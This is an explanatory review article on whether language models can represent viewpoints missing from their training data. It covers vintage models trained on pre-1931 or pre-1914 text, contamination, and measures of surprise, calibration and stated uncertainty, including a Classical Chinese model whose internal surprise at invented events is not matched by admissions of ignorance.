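# Can Language Models Represent Viewpoints Outside Their Training Data, and Can Humility and Curiosity Be Trained?

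## What it means for a viewpoint to lie outside the training data

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn to do this from a huge collection of writing. Some periods, peoples and opinions fill much of that collection, while others barely appear. Researchers are testing whether a model can accurately describe a viewpoint missing from its training text, whether training on broader text helps, and whether further training can make a model admit ignorance or ask about what it is missing. Their experiments withhold different material and define success differently, so the terms need defining before the results can be understood.

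### How training sets the boundary

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a passage and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to make the right token more probable. After billions or trillions of examples, the result is a base model, which continues a text in the manner of its training texts. Post-training covers everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for desirable ones and penalized for undesirable ones. The reward can come from people's preferences or from a program that checks the answer. Using a program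 is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it suits mathematics and code.

Material left out of one training stage may still be present in another. For example, developers might leave a country's survey answers out of fine-tuning even though the pretraining text includes thousands of web pages about that country. Anyone who claims that something was absent from a model's training data therefore has to specify the stage.

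In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) show how much a model can depend on its corpus. They compare very simple models that only count short word sequences, one built from Shakespeare and one from the *Wall Street Journal*. The two generate sentences with almost nothing in common, and neither would be much use for predicting the other's corpus. But a usable model must also give some probability to phrases missing from its corpus, such as "ruby slippers" when the corpus contains "ruby" and "slippers" only separately. Similarly, a model might be able to reconstruct a viewpoint missing from its training data if the data contains enough information about a group's interests and the matter in dispute.

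Testing whether that happens requires held-out data, meaning material that researchers kept out of training. If some of it gets into the training data, the scores come out too high, a problem that Jurafsky and Martin call data contamination. When a model is pretrained on much of the public internet, it is hard to be sure that anything was held out. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) therefore starts with a toy case, in which a small model is trained from scratch on stories without spelling mistakes and then tested on stories with deliberate typos. Vintage models give researchers the same kind of control with historical text, because they are trained only on text from before a chosen date. Broad pretraining also makes success harder to interpret. It leaves fewer subjects unfamiliar to the model, but a model can look robust merely because the test resembles its pretraining text, as *From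 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

### Five kinds of held-out test

Researchers call a test out-of-distribution when it differs from the model's training data. The label is nearly useless unless they also specify how the test differs. Five kinds of difference matter for viewpoints.

| What is new | How to construct the test | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| A later date | Stop the training text at a cutoff and test on material from after it | Most of the language, many people and institutions |
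| An event | Ask about something the training text never describes, because it is recent, obscure or invented | The people and places involved |
| A question | Hide some survey or quiz questions and train on the rest | The respondents and their answers to related questions |
| A population | Hide every answer from one country or group | All the questions, as other groups answered them |
| A task format | Train on multiple-choice items, for example, and test in open conversation | All the facts the task requires |

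*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers test language software, covers most of these cases. Its taxonomy includes later time periods, different subpopulations, new tasks, reworded versions of an old task, and changes of language, which in practice often come with a change of population. It has no category for unseen events. These need their own row because an event's date doesn't determine whether it appears in the training data. An invented battle can be set in the middle of a well-documented century, and a newspaper from after the cutoff can be full of old news.

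Some notation that Hupkes and colleagues use helps to explain why these tests measure different things. Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the right answer. The data then follow a joint distribution

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

so a test can depart from training in the inputs, in the answers that go with a given input, or in both. Hiding a survey question changes the inputs. Hiding a population can leave the wording of every question untouched while the right answers change. Naming the new group in the prompt signals that a change is due, without supplying the change.

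A model fine-tuned on surveys from forty countries may predict those countries' answers to a held-out question quite well, because people's answers are correlated. Someone's views on religion, for example, help predict their views on divorce. A forty-first country might combine the same beliefs differently, and the fine-tuning data would not reveal this. The model could also predict answers to the new question and from the new country when choosing from a list of options, yet fall back on a generic opinion in conversation. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) warns that there is no *a priori* reason why success on one out-of-distribution test should carry over to a test of another kind of shift.

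Scores on two tests of unfamiliar material can rise together during training just because the model is getting better at the task in general, and this improvement can be mistaken for an ability to handle the unfamiliar. To control for it, Boglioni and colleagues predict each unfamiliar score from the score on familiar material, then check whether the differences between the actual and predicted scores are correlated.

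### Noticing the unfamiliar

Suppose someone asks a model what the fishermen of a certain port thought of a new harbour tax, and the training text contains nothing about it. The model could show three abilities, each measured differently. The first is noticing, which here means that the model's computations differ detectably from those it performs on familiar material. The second is representing the fishermen's view accurately, which means that the answer matches what they thought. The third is telling the user that the answer is a guess.

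For noticing, the usual one is perplexity, a measure of how surprised a model is by a text. Jurafsky and Martin define it as the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to the text, adjusted for length. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = P(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_N)^{-1/N}$$

Suppose a language has three words: red, blue and green. If a model gives each word a probability of one third, its perplexity on "red red red red blue" is 3, the number of equally likely words at each step. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same text, because it assigns a high probability to four of the five words. On a text with no red in it, the second model's perplexity rises to 10.

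Perplexity can be high even when a model is not ignorant of the subject. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so uncertainty there reflects missing knowledge and is called epistemic. "Vänern is" could continue in many reasonable ways, and the resulting uncertainty, called aleatoric, would remain however much the model learned. An experimenter who uses perplexity to measure unfamiliarity therefore has to compare closely matched texts. Comparing raw perplexities across models is also risky, since Jurafsky and Martin restrict such comparisons to models with identical vocabularies.

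### Representing a view

The fishermen probably did not all agree. In most survey experiments, a model has to reproduce a distribution of answers, such as how many people are strongly in favour and how many are mildly against. Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match another. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it because it takes account of the order of the answers on a scale. Predicting 9 where people said 10 is a small error and predicting 1 is a large one, but a count of exact matches would score them the same.

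*ChronoCulture* (2026) gives the calculation. Number the answer options from lowest to highest. Let $H_j$ be the share of people who chose option $j$ or anything below it, $M_j$ the same cumulative share in the model's simulated answers, and $d_j$ the distance on the scale from option $j$ to the next one up. Then, summing over every option except the highest,

$$W = \sum_{j} d_j\,\lvert H_j - M_j \rvert$$

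Suppose half the fishermen answer 1 and half answer 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the model answers 3 every time. The cumulative shares differ by 0.5 at each of the four steps, so the distance is 2, meaning every simulated answer would have to move two places. Dividing by the length of the scale, as *ChronoCulture* does, gives 0.5, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. This division matters when comparing papers, because a raw distance of 2 is half the length of a five-point scale but less than a quarter of the length of a ten-point one.

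The model in this example matches the average opinion exactly but misses the disagreement entirely. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) adds a second measure to detect this failure, dispersion retention, which is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones. A value of 1 means the model has kept the full spread, and the value here is 0 because its answers are all the same.

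### Stating how sure one is

If a model attaches a confidence to each answer, researchers can check the confidence against the record. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated when, among answers given with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is right. Of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error measures the departure from this ideal. Researchers sort $n$ answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

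$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model gives ten answers at 80% confidence and six are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 points. With no other answers, its expected calibration error is 0.20. If it also gives thirty answers at 50% confidence and fifteen are right, the error falls to 0.05, because three quarters of its answers are now in a group whose confidence matches its accuracy.

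What a calibration error means depends partly on how confidence is measured. Guo and colleagues used the probability that a network computes for its chosen answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instead have the model write its confidence as a number in its reply, and sort those numbers into ten bins. The computed and written figures can differ. A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and gives 60% confidence for every answer has an error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

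### Why the three abilities come apart

Pretraining creates no obvious link between a model's internal uncertainty and what it says. The model is trained to predict what a human author wrote next, and when an author wrote "I do not know", the phrase reflected the author's ignorance, not gaps in what the model has learned. So a base model could register strong surprise at an invented event and still continue the passage fluently. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) is built around this distinction between internal surprise and stated uncertainty. The paper also points to the opposite possibility, that a model uses humble language without being uncertain. In Classical Chinese texts, a minister may begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer in confident detail, and a model can learn this formula as a matter of style.

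Accuracy is also separate. Surprise can show that a sentence about the harbour tax is unfamiliar to a model, but not what anyone thinks of the tax. A model can also be right about the fishermen without finding their view unfamiliar, either because it made a sound inference from related text or because the fishermen happened to agree with most people in the corpus. And a frank "I have no information about this port" is a good answer in one respect, but it doesn't represent anyone's view. An experiment that measures one of the three therefore doesn't settle the other two.

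### Humility and curiosity as experiments use the words

Epistemic humility means recognising the limits of one's knowledge and reflecting them in what one says. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) similarly describes a disposition to acknowledge those limits and admit them to others. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that good calibration would not be enough for humility. Dispositions are hard to observe, so experimenters look for behaviour that would accompany them.

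*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents, which are language models connected to tools such as web search. It breaks humility into three behaviours. *Identify* means recognising a conflict or gap while working. *Solve* means then making a fresh attempt to close the gap, for instance with a new search, and finishing the task. *Escalate* means acknowledging remaining doubt in the final reply, and is measured only when the answer was wrong. An agent can show any one of these behaviours without the others.

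In the controlled part of the test, each question appears once with passages that contradict each other and once with passages that agree. The second version is essential because a model that expressed doubt about everything would look humble if it were tested only on the contradictory passages. Sun and colleagues score *Identify* so that false alarms count as much as missed conflicts. Always expressing doubt lowers precision (the share of flagged conflicts that are real), and never expressing it lowers recall (the share of real conflicts that the model flags).

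In these experiments, curiosity means asking questions that seek missing knowledge, assumptions or alternatives. Unlike in ordinary speech, it doesn't imply a wish to know. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) treats epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty an experiment could reduce, and counts asking a user to clarify as an experiment. A question can therefore be valued by how much uncertainty it is expected to remove.

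One illustration is a baker who does not know which of four flavourings (vanilla, almond, lemon or coffee) a family likes best. If all four are equally likely, the baker's uncertainty is 2 bits, or two yes-or-no questions. Asking "Is it vanilla or almond?" removes 1 bit whatever the answer. Asking "Is it coffee?" removes only about 0.8 bits on average, because the answer is probably no, which leaves three candidates. A question whose answer the baker already knows removes nothing, so counting question marks is a poor way to measure curiosity.

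The arithmetic depends on the list of flavourings. If the family's favourite is cardamom and the baker has never considered it, a question gets no credit for uncovering it, because questions are scored only against the four flavourings on the list. Questions that uncover a viewpoint missing from the training data may also get no credit, so experimenters who want to reward questions about it need another standard for a good question.

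## Models trained only on text from before 1914 or 1931

A vintage model whose training text ends in 1930 should contain no account of the Second World War, provided no later text slipped into the training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present talkie, the largest vintage model they know of. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers chose that cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

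They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web pages. Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests, partly because many of the questions would have made no sense in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halves the gap, and the two models score similarly on language comprehension and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans explain some of the remaining gap. In their experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts achieved only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple clean-up of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70%.

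A low score on a modern test can reflect unfamiliar English as well as missing knowledge. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested TypewriterLM, a model whose training text ends in 1913, on common-sense questions about timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing. They had a modern model rewrite some of the questions in old-fashioned prose, so "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". With the rewritten questions, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Talkie's accuracy barely changed.

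### Surprise at later events

To see how talkie responds to the world after 1930, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They measured talkie's surprise at each one in bits per byte, a relative of perplexity:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

A 100-byte description scores 1.2 if the model assigns it a probability of $2^{-120}$. The length in bytes doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so this measure can also compare models with different vocabularies.

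Talkie's surprise scores rise for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then level off. This is noticing in the sense defined earlier, but the curve alone doesn't show what causes the rise. A sentence about a television broadcast or a computer contains words that were rare or absent in 1930, which would raise its score even if the event were easy to foresee.

An experiment in Polish shows how large the effect of vocabulary can be. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small models on text published from 1800 to 1918, then placed older and newer words in matched sentences. For the largest model, with 349 million parameters, encoding the newer words took about 3.1 more bits per byte than encoding the older ones. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap.

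### Forecasts, and a boundary that talkie cannot find

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie predicted a 2026 Europe of a billion people, crossed by iron railroads, with steamships linking London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so this forecast seems to draw on text written well before the cutoff. When asked about a second world war, talkie's reply was that none was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", followed by a list of possible flashpoints, including one between China and Japan. Yet in another user's test, according to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, it predicted a world war in 1936. Each reply is one sample from the many that the corpus makes plausible, so finding out what talkie generally predicts would require asking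 many times, in different words.

Levine and colleagues also had vintage models write short Python programs, a task with no counterpart in their training text. Each prompt included several programs as examples, and a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern models trained on web text, which includes code, although larger vintage models did slightly better. Every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a program that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the program that moves it back by changing a plus sign to a minus. The developers think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. A one-character change, with 100 attempts allowed, is weak evidence for that, but the result does show that a prompt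 can supply some of what the training text lacks.

Talkie apparently cannot work out where its own knowledge ends. According to Futurism, Duvenaud said that it has no standing instructions telling it the date and that, as far as the team can tell, it isn't yet capable enough to find its cutoff by introspection. Researchers can see a bend in the surprise curve only because they know when each event happened and can sort the results by decade. Talkie processes one text at a time, and a high surprise score could mean that the text describes something from 1955, something obscure from 1855, or something that never happened.

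Talkie's corpus contains indirect evidence of its cutoff, since dates up to 1930 are common in it and later ones are rare. A more capable model might infer the cutoff from this. But the surprise itself doesn't give a model a usable estimate of where its knowledge stops, much as a Classical Chinese model can register an invented event without indicating in its output that the event is unfamiliar. Asking a model for its cutoff isn't reliable either. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026), which describes a model trained on Chinese text selected as older than 1840, points out that such a question tests how well a model follows instructions as well as what it knows.

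### What a before-and-after ratio can show

A second test of surprise used TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. Luo and colleagues also tested several other vintage models and Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model from Meta. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries, gave each model the description and year of each event, and compared its average surprise at events from before and after its own cutoff.

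| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Bits per byte before | Bits per byte after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
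| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

(The figures for talkie, TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 are for the base models. Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, was not in this comparison.)

Llama 3.1, the modern baseline, has the highest ratio, but its ratio compares events before and after 2023, and only 38 events fall after that date. This is weak evidence that modern models also predict descriptions of events less accurately once the events fall after the end of their training text. Llama's curve over the whole timeline is more useful. It stays roughly flat through 1913 and 1930, so Wikipedia's descriptions of twentieth-century events are not inherently harder for models to predict.

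The ratio also depends on how much a model has learned about the past. Talkie and TypewriterLM have almost identical surprise after their cutoffs, but talkie's ratio is higher because its surprise at earlier events is lower. TimeCapsuleLLM, which was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, has the lowest ratio, but Luo and colleagues also found that it could not correctly date and describe any event from that period. A low ratio can therefore result from having learned little about the past, so a ranking by ratio is weak evidence of which model has the cleanest cutoff.

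Liu ran a more controlled version with Chinese court annals, dividing a vintage model's surprise at each passage by a modern model's surprise at the same passage to cancel out differences in difficulty. For Lüshi-1840, this relative surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, compared with about 1.00 for modern general-purpose models. Liu then trained smaller models with and without court records and books from after the cutoff. The additions made up less than 3% of the text but lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models' scores diverged from the 1820s onward, exactly when the added records begin.

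So the measure reflects the years covered by particular sources in a model's training data, but it doesn't identify a cutoff year. Lüshi-1840's surprise was already rising in the 1820s because the main court chronicles in its corpus stop at 1820. The measure can also miss contamination. An earlier version of the model was trained on thousands of mentions of emperors who reigned after 1850, and the surprise test did not reveal them. Liu found the problem only by asking the model to continue a list of reign names, which it did correctly past the intended cutoff.

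### How later knowledge leaks in

Levine and colleagues' own model, talkie, is contaminated with later information, although they describe vintage models as free of contamination by construction. They show it answering that Franklin Roosevelt was president from 1933 and listing New Deal laws. They attribute this knowledge to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version, but Luo and colleagues also got the released chat model to date the New Deal to 1933 in one run. The 13-billion-parameter model also contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This makes talkie's forecasts harder to interpret, since its answer that a second world war is unlikely comes from a model with some information about that war.

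Later knowledge leaks into the training data mostly through documents that look old. A book from 1925 may carry an introduction or footnotes from decades later, and a library catalogue may give the wrong date. Modern image-reading models also sometimes insert modern facts into the pages they transcribe. To reduce leakage, talkie's developers filtered documents with a program to detect anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

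Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library records that date a whole series by its first issue. A series on American mineral resources began in 1882, so its later volumes passed the filter, including one that describes the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. An early version of the model could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because all volumes of the journal of the House of Representatives were dated to 1789, when it began. In the Polish corpus, Kocur found 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. They passed because the filter relied on the library's classification, which was for the original works.

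To estimate how much later knowledge leaks through, Luo and colleagues asked the vintage models to date and explain 1,744 of their events. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. Talkie's chat version passed on 34.5% of events before its cutoff and none after it. The better of TypewriterLM's two chat versions passed on 6.2% before its cutoff and 0.1% after. Under a looser standard that required only a correct added detail, talkie passed on 0.9% of events after the cutoff and TypewriterLM on 0.6%.

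These rates are low, but TypewriterLM's is weaker evidence against leakage than it seems, because a model that recalls only 6% of the events inside its period would probably fail to recall most of what leaked in from outside it. The test also covers only events, and Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 could have leaked in too and would be much harder to detect. That is the more serious risk for anyone using such a model to study the moral views of its period.

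### Modern habits from post-training

Even a perfectly filtered corpus produces only a base model, and turning that into a chatbot normally requires example conversations. Ready-made examples are modern, so Levine and colleagues made their first question-and-answer pairs from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old reference works. But they then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's replies, and trained talkie toward the replies it judged better. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of fine-tuning used conversations between talkie and another Claude model.

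The developers acknowledge that this makes talkie behave anachronistically. The earlier 7-billion-parameter version ended up producing listicles, the numbered lists common on websites. That habit is easy to spot, but a judge that rewards balanced or tactful answers could also soften the opinions of 1930, which would be harder to notice. The developers hope eventually to use vintage models as the judges.

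TypewriterLM's developers restrict the words instead. Each answer in its fine-tuning data comes from a passage written before 1914. If $V(p)$ is the set of words in passage $p$ and $A$ is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", a program accepts an answer only when every word in it belongs to

$$V(p) \cup A$$

Numbers must appear in the passage too. The program allows limited changes, such as a different word ending or a corrected scanning error, and rejects all others. For example, an answer drawn from a passage on farming cannot use the word "sustainable" unless the word appears in the passage.

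Luo and colleagues built 1,000 single-turn examples in this way, using questions that Claude wrote and people reviewed. They added 30 longer dialogues from old books and parliamentary debates. They also trained TypewriterLM itself to write questions for existing answers, which gave them another 287,860 question-answer pairs.

The rule keeps out modern vocabulary, but modern models still helped select the examples, and old words can express new ideas. The rule may also make the answers worse. When GPT-4o-mini compared answers to 376 prompts, it chose those of TypewriterLM's two chat versions over GPT-1900's only 46.5% and 42.0% of the time, although GPT-1900 is less than half the size. GPT-1900 was trained on answers that a modern model wrote freely. The paper doesn't measure whether the rule preserves the period's moral or political outlook.

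### Telling a modern model to forget

Telling an ordinary chatbot that its knowledge ends in a certain year would be much cheaper than training a model only on old text. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on direct questions about later facts, such as who is president, and about 70% of the time on words that had acquired new meanings.

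But for questions that later events affect only indirectly, the success rate was 19.2%. Suppose a model must behave as if its knowledge ended in 2018, and someone asks when Tokyo will host the Olympics. The right answer is 2020, the year then scheduled. Answering 2021 depends on knowing about the pandemic, which the question never mentions. Models trained to reason at length did better on such questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 succeeded about half the time.

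Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that the model did better when prompted to restate its cutoff and then recall a relevant fact and its date before answering. On a filtered set of the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling it to think step by step cut the share to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that spelling out the reasoning brings later facts into the answer.

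They also asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 named events had ever occurred, while having it pretend that its knowledge ended in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. Their prompt raised the average success rate from 72% to nearly 90%. But the correct answer was always "No", so a model that denied every event would have scored 100%.

These are mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow the instruction more consistently. But the instruction doesn't remove what a model has learned about later events. A historian who asked such a model what Europeans expected in 1930 would have trouble telling whether hindsight had shaped the answer, especially if it mentioned no later events.

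### Keeping the future out and getting the past right

A vintage model has less hindsight to suppress, but that doesn't make it good at describing the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of model on 866 questions built from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Many questions specify whose view the answer should express. One asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian would have answered in 1922. The historian credited Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One wrong answer, taken from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay. Both views belong to the period, so a model that only sounds old can't reliably tell which answer is right.

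The result depends on how the researchers test the models. When they measured how much probability each model gave to the real answer compared with the wrong ones, talkie's base version ranked first among the models whose probabilities they could inspect. It chose the right passage on 24.9% of the questions that called for writing in a given voice, against 13.6% for its modern twin, and on 44.0% of factual questions, against 34.1%. Since the two models differ mainly in their training text, this is good evidence that training only on a period's writing brings a model's predictions closer to that writing. Some of the advantage comes from style, because a model trained on the web gives low probability to longer answers in old prose.

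When the models had to write the answers themselves, the order reversed. On a scale where genuine period passages average 90, talkie's chat version scored 32.9 for writing in a given voice and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7. A Claude model judged the answers, and six human readers agreed with its ranking of paired answers 69% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. GPT-5.4's score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers gave it descriptions of the wrong writer or setting, so its answers did depend on the viewpoint it was asked to represent.

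The stronger models still tend towards caricature. They put "thee" and "thou" into novels where nobody would have used them and make female characters too pious. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that can reflect on the difference between past and present, rather than models trained without knowledge of the present. That seems right for chatbots, at least on these results, but such a model doesn't help a researcher who needs to know what a model would infer without hindsight.

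Talkie's weak writing may also be partly due to its small size. In April 2026 its developers said they were training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. In mid-September the project's page still described it as a plan. The developers also estimated that their text collection could grow to more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT.

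### What talking to talkie changed

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used talkie to study people living now. People tend to think that morality has declined, although surveys repeated over decades don't support this. In a preregistered experiment (one whose plan was published in advance), 240 people in the United States and Britain talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5.

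The main task was to predict how the assigned model would judge four situations and what reason it would give. One was a married woman taking a job when her husband already earned enough for the household. Before and after the task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest and good.

Among those who talked to talkie, the average rating of people a hundred years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while the rating of people today hardly changed. The belief in moral decline, measured as the gap between the two ratings, shrank by 0.79 points more than among those who talked to GPT-5.5, a standardized effect of 0.56, which is conventionally considered medium. The effect was smaller (0.39) for ratings of how well people lived up to their values.

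Participants who talked with talkie also reported gaining more insight from the conversation (an effect of 0.41), mostly because it changed how they saw the past and present. They showed little sign of reconsidering their own values. The participants who best predicted talkie's answers didn't change their minds more than the others, so the shift in opinion doesn't seem to have come from learning to take talkie's perspective accurately.

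Yakura and colleagues warn that none of this shows what people in 1930 believed, because talkie extrapolates from what literate and well-connected people wrote and libraries preserved. The participants also knew they were talking to a historical model, and GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size, style and ability as well as cutoff. Talkie's modern twin would have been a closer comparison. The researchers measured opinions only minutes after the conversation, so the change may not have lasted.

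None of these papers tests whether a vintage model can follow a later moral view once someone explains it, or represent that view fairly without adopting it. Participants in Yakura and colleagues' study came closest to trying this when they asked talkie about women's rights, racial equality and homosexuality. They often pointed out that its general support for equality didn't match its judgments about particular groups. The paper doesn't report whether talkie could accurately restate the views the participants were defending.

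## A Classical Chinese model that registers the unfamiliar but does not say so

Talkie's surprise rises at events after 1930, but the newer words in descriptions of those events may partly explain the rise. Inventing events and describing them in the language of the training text avoids this problem. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Learned Scholar Without Self-Awareness* (also titled *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*). They used Classical Chinese, the literary language of Chinese writers from antiquity until the early twentieth century. They measured how much invented events surprised a model, and whether it admitted ignorance more often when a question was unfamiliar.

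### A corpus small enough to search

The model has 318 million parameters. Chen and colleagues trained it from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of dynastic histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist and Daoist scriptures, medical works and poems. They removed all Latin letters and Arabic numerals from the text and did no post-training.

Chen and colleagues estimate that all the digitized Classical Chinese in the world comes to 5 to 10 gigabytes, and their own collection is about 5. They could search their whole corpus for a phrase, which makes it unusually clear what is outside the training data. The developers of an English chatbot would struggle to prove that no web page mentions a particular invented battle.

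The model's training data was limited by language, not by date. When asked what the internet is, the model replied in the style of a Qing dynasty order about trial manufacturing and naval exercises. The data may also include some modern Chinese, because the researchers used a program to separate it from the classical text of one chronicle.

### Real, invented and half-invented events

The main test used three groups of 92 historical prompts. The prompts give dates as years of an emperor's reign, converted here.

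| Group | Example | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real | In 121 BC, the general Huo Qubing marched out from Longxi | 31.3 |
| Fabricated | In 646, Emperor Taizong ordered the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire | 74.7 |
| Half-fabricated | In 1057, the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination and presented the art of flying | 132.8 |

The fabricated prompts have 2.39 times the perplexity of the real ones. Perplexity is an inverse probability per token, so the ratio converts directly into bits:

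$$\log_2 \frac{74.7}{31.3} \approx \log_2 2.39 \approx 1.26 \text{ bits per token}$$

The model assigns a typical token in a fabricated prompt about 42% of the probability it assigns one in a real prompt. Over 12 tokens, this gap compounds to about 15 bits, making the fabricated sentence roughly 35,000 times less probable. For the half-fabricated prompts, the ratio is 4.24, or about 2.1 bits per token.

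These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups overlap. The real and fabricated averages are about one standard deviation apart. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a random fabricated prompt would have a higher perplexity than a random real one only about 77% of the time. A fixed threshold would also separate them poorly, because the signal appears only when researchers compare closely matched prompts. In a separate comparison, ordinary classical prompts averaged a perplexity of 229, while a set of fabricated events averaged only 29 because they were described in very common historical phrasing.

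The model's continuations don't reveal the difference. One prompt has Zhang Qian, a real envoy of the Han dynasty, return from India and present the art of flying. In one continuation the emperor "was greatly pleased" and gave Zhang Qian a title that the real envoy held. Chen and colleagues measured the model's surprise at the prompt, which they wrote themselves. Given the prompt, the model predicts what would follow in a text that contains it, and in a court history a pleased emperor is a good guess.

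### Counting admissions of ignorance

To measure stated doubt, the researchers sampled 30 to 50 answers to each question and counted phrases from a fixed list, such as "do not know", "have never heard", "how could one know" and "some say". They repeated this at seven checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). On average, the phrases appeared in 8.3% of answers to familiar questions and 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar ones, though humility would require more doubt about the unfamiliar questions.

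According to Chen and colleagues, this happens because the model learned to use the courtly formula "this foolish minister does not know" in the kind of exchange where it usually appears. A question about mobile phones doesn't resemble those exchanges, so the model is less likely to use the formula.

The difference between 8.3% and 3.5% passes a conventional significance test (p = 0.023), but the test assumes that the seven checkpoints are independent, and they are not, because they all come from one training run. The reversal is therefore only suggestive. The simpler finding, that unfamiliar questions did not produce more admissions of ignorance, has better support.

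The paper also reports that the internal signal grew during training, from a ratio of 1.21 to 1.50, while stated doubt on unfamiliar questions stayed between 2% and 4%. But each group had only three prompts, so even the ratio of 1.50 could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

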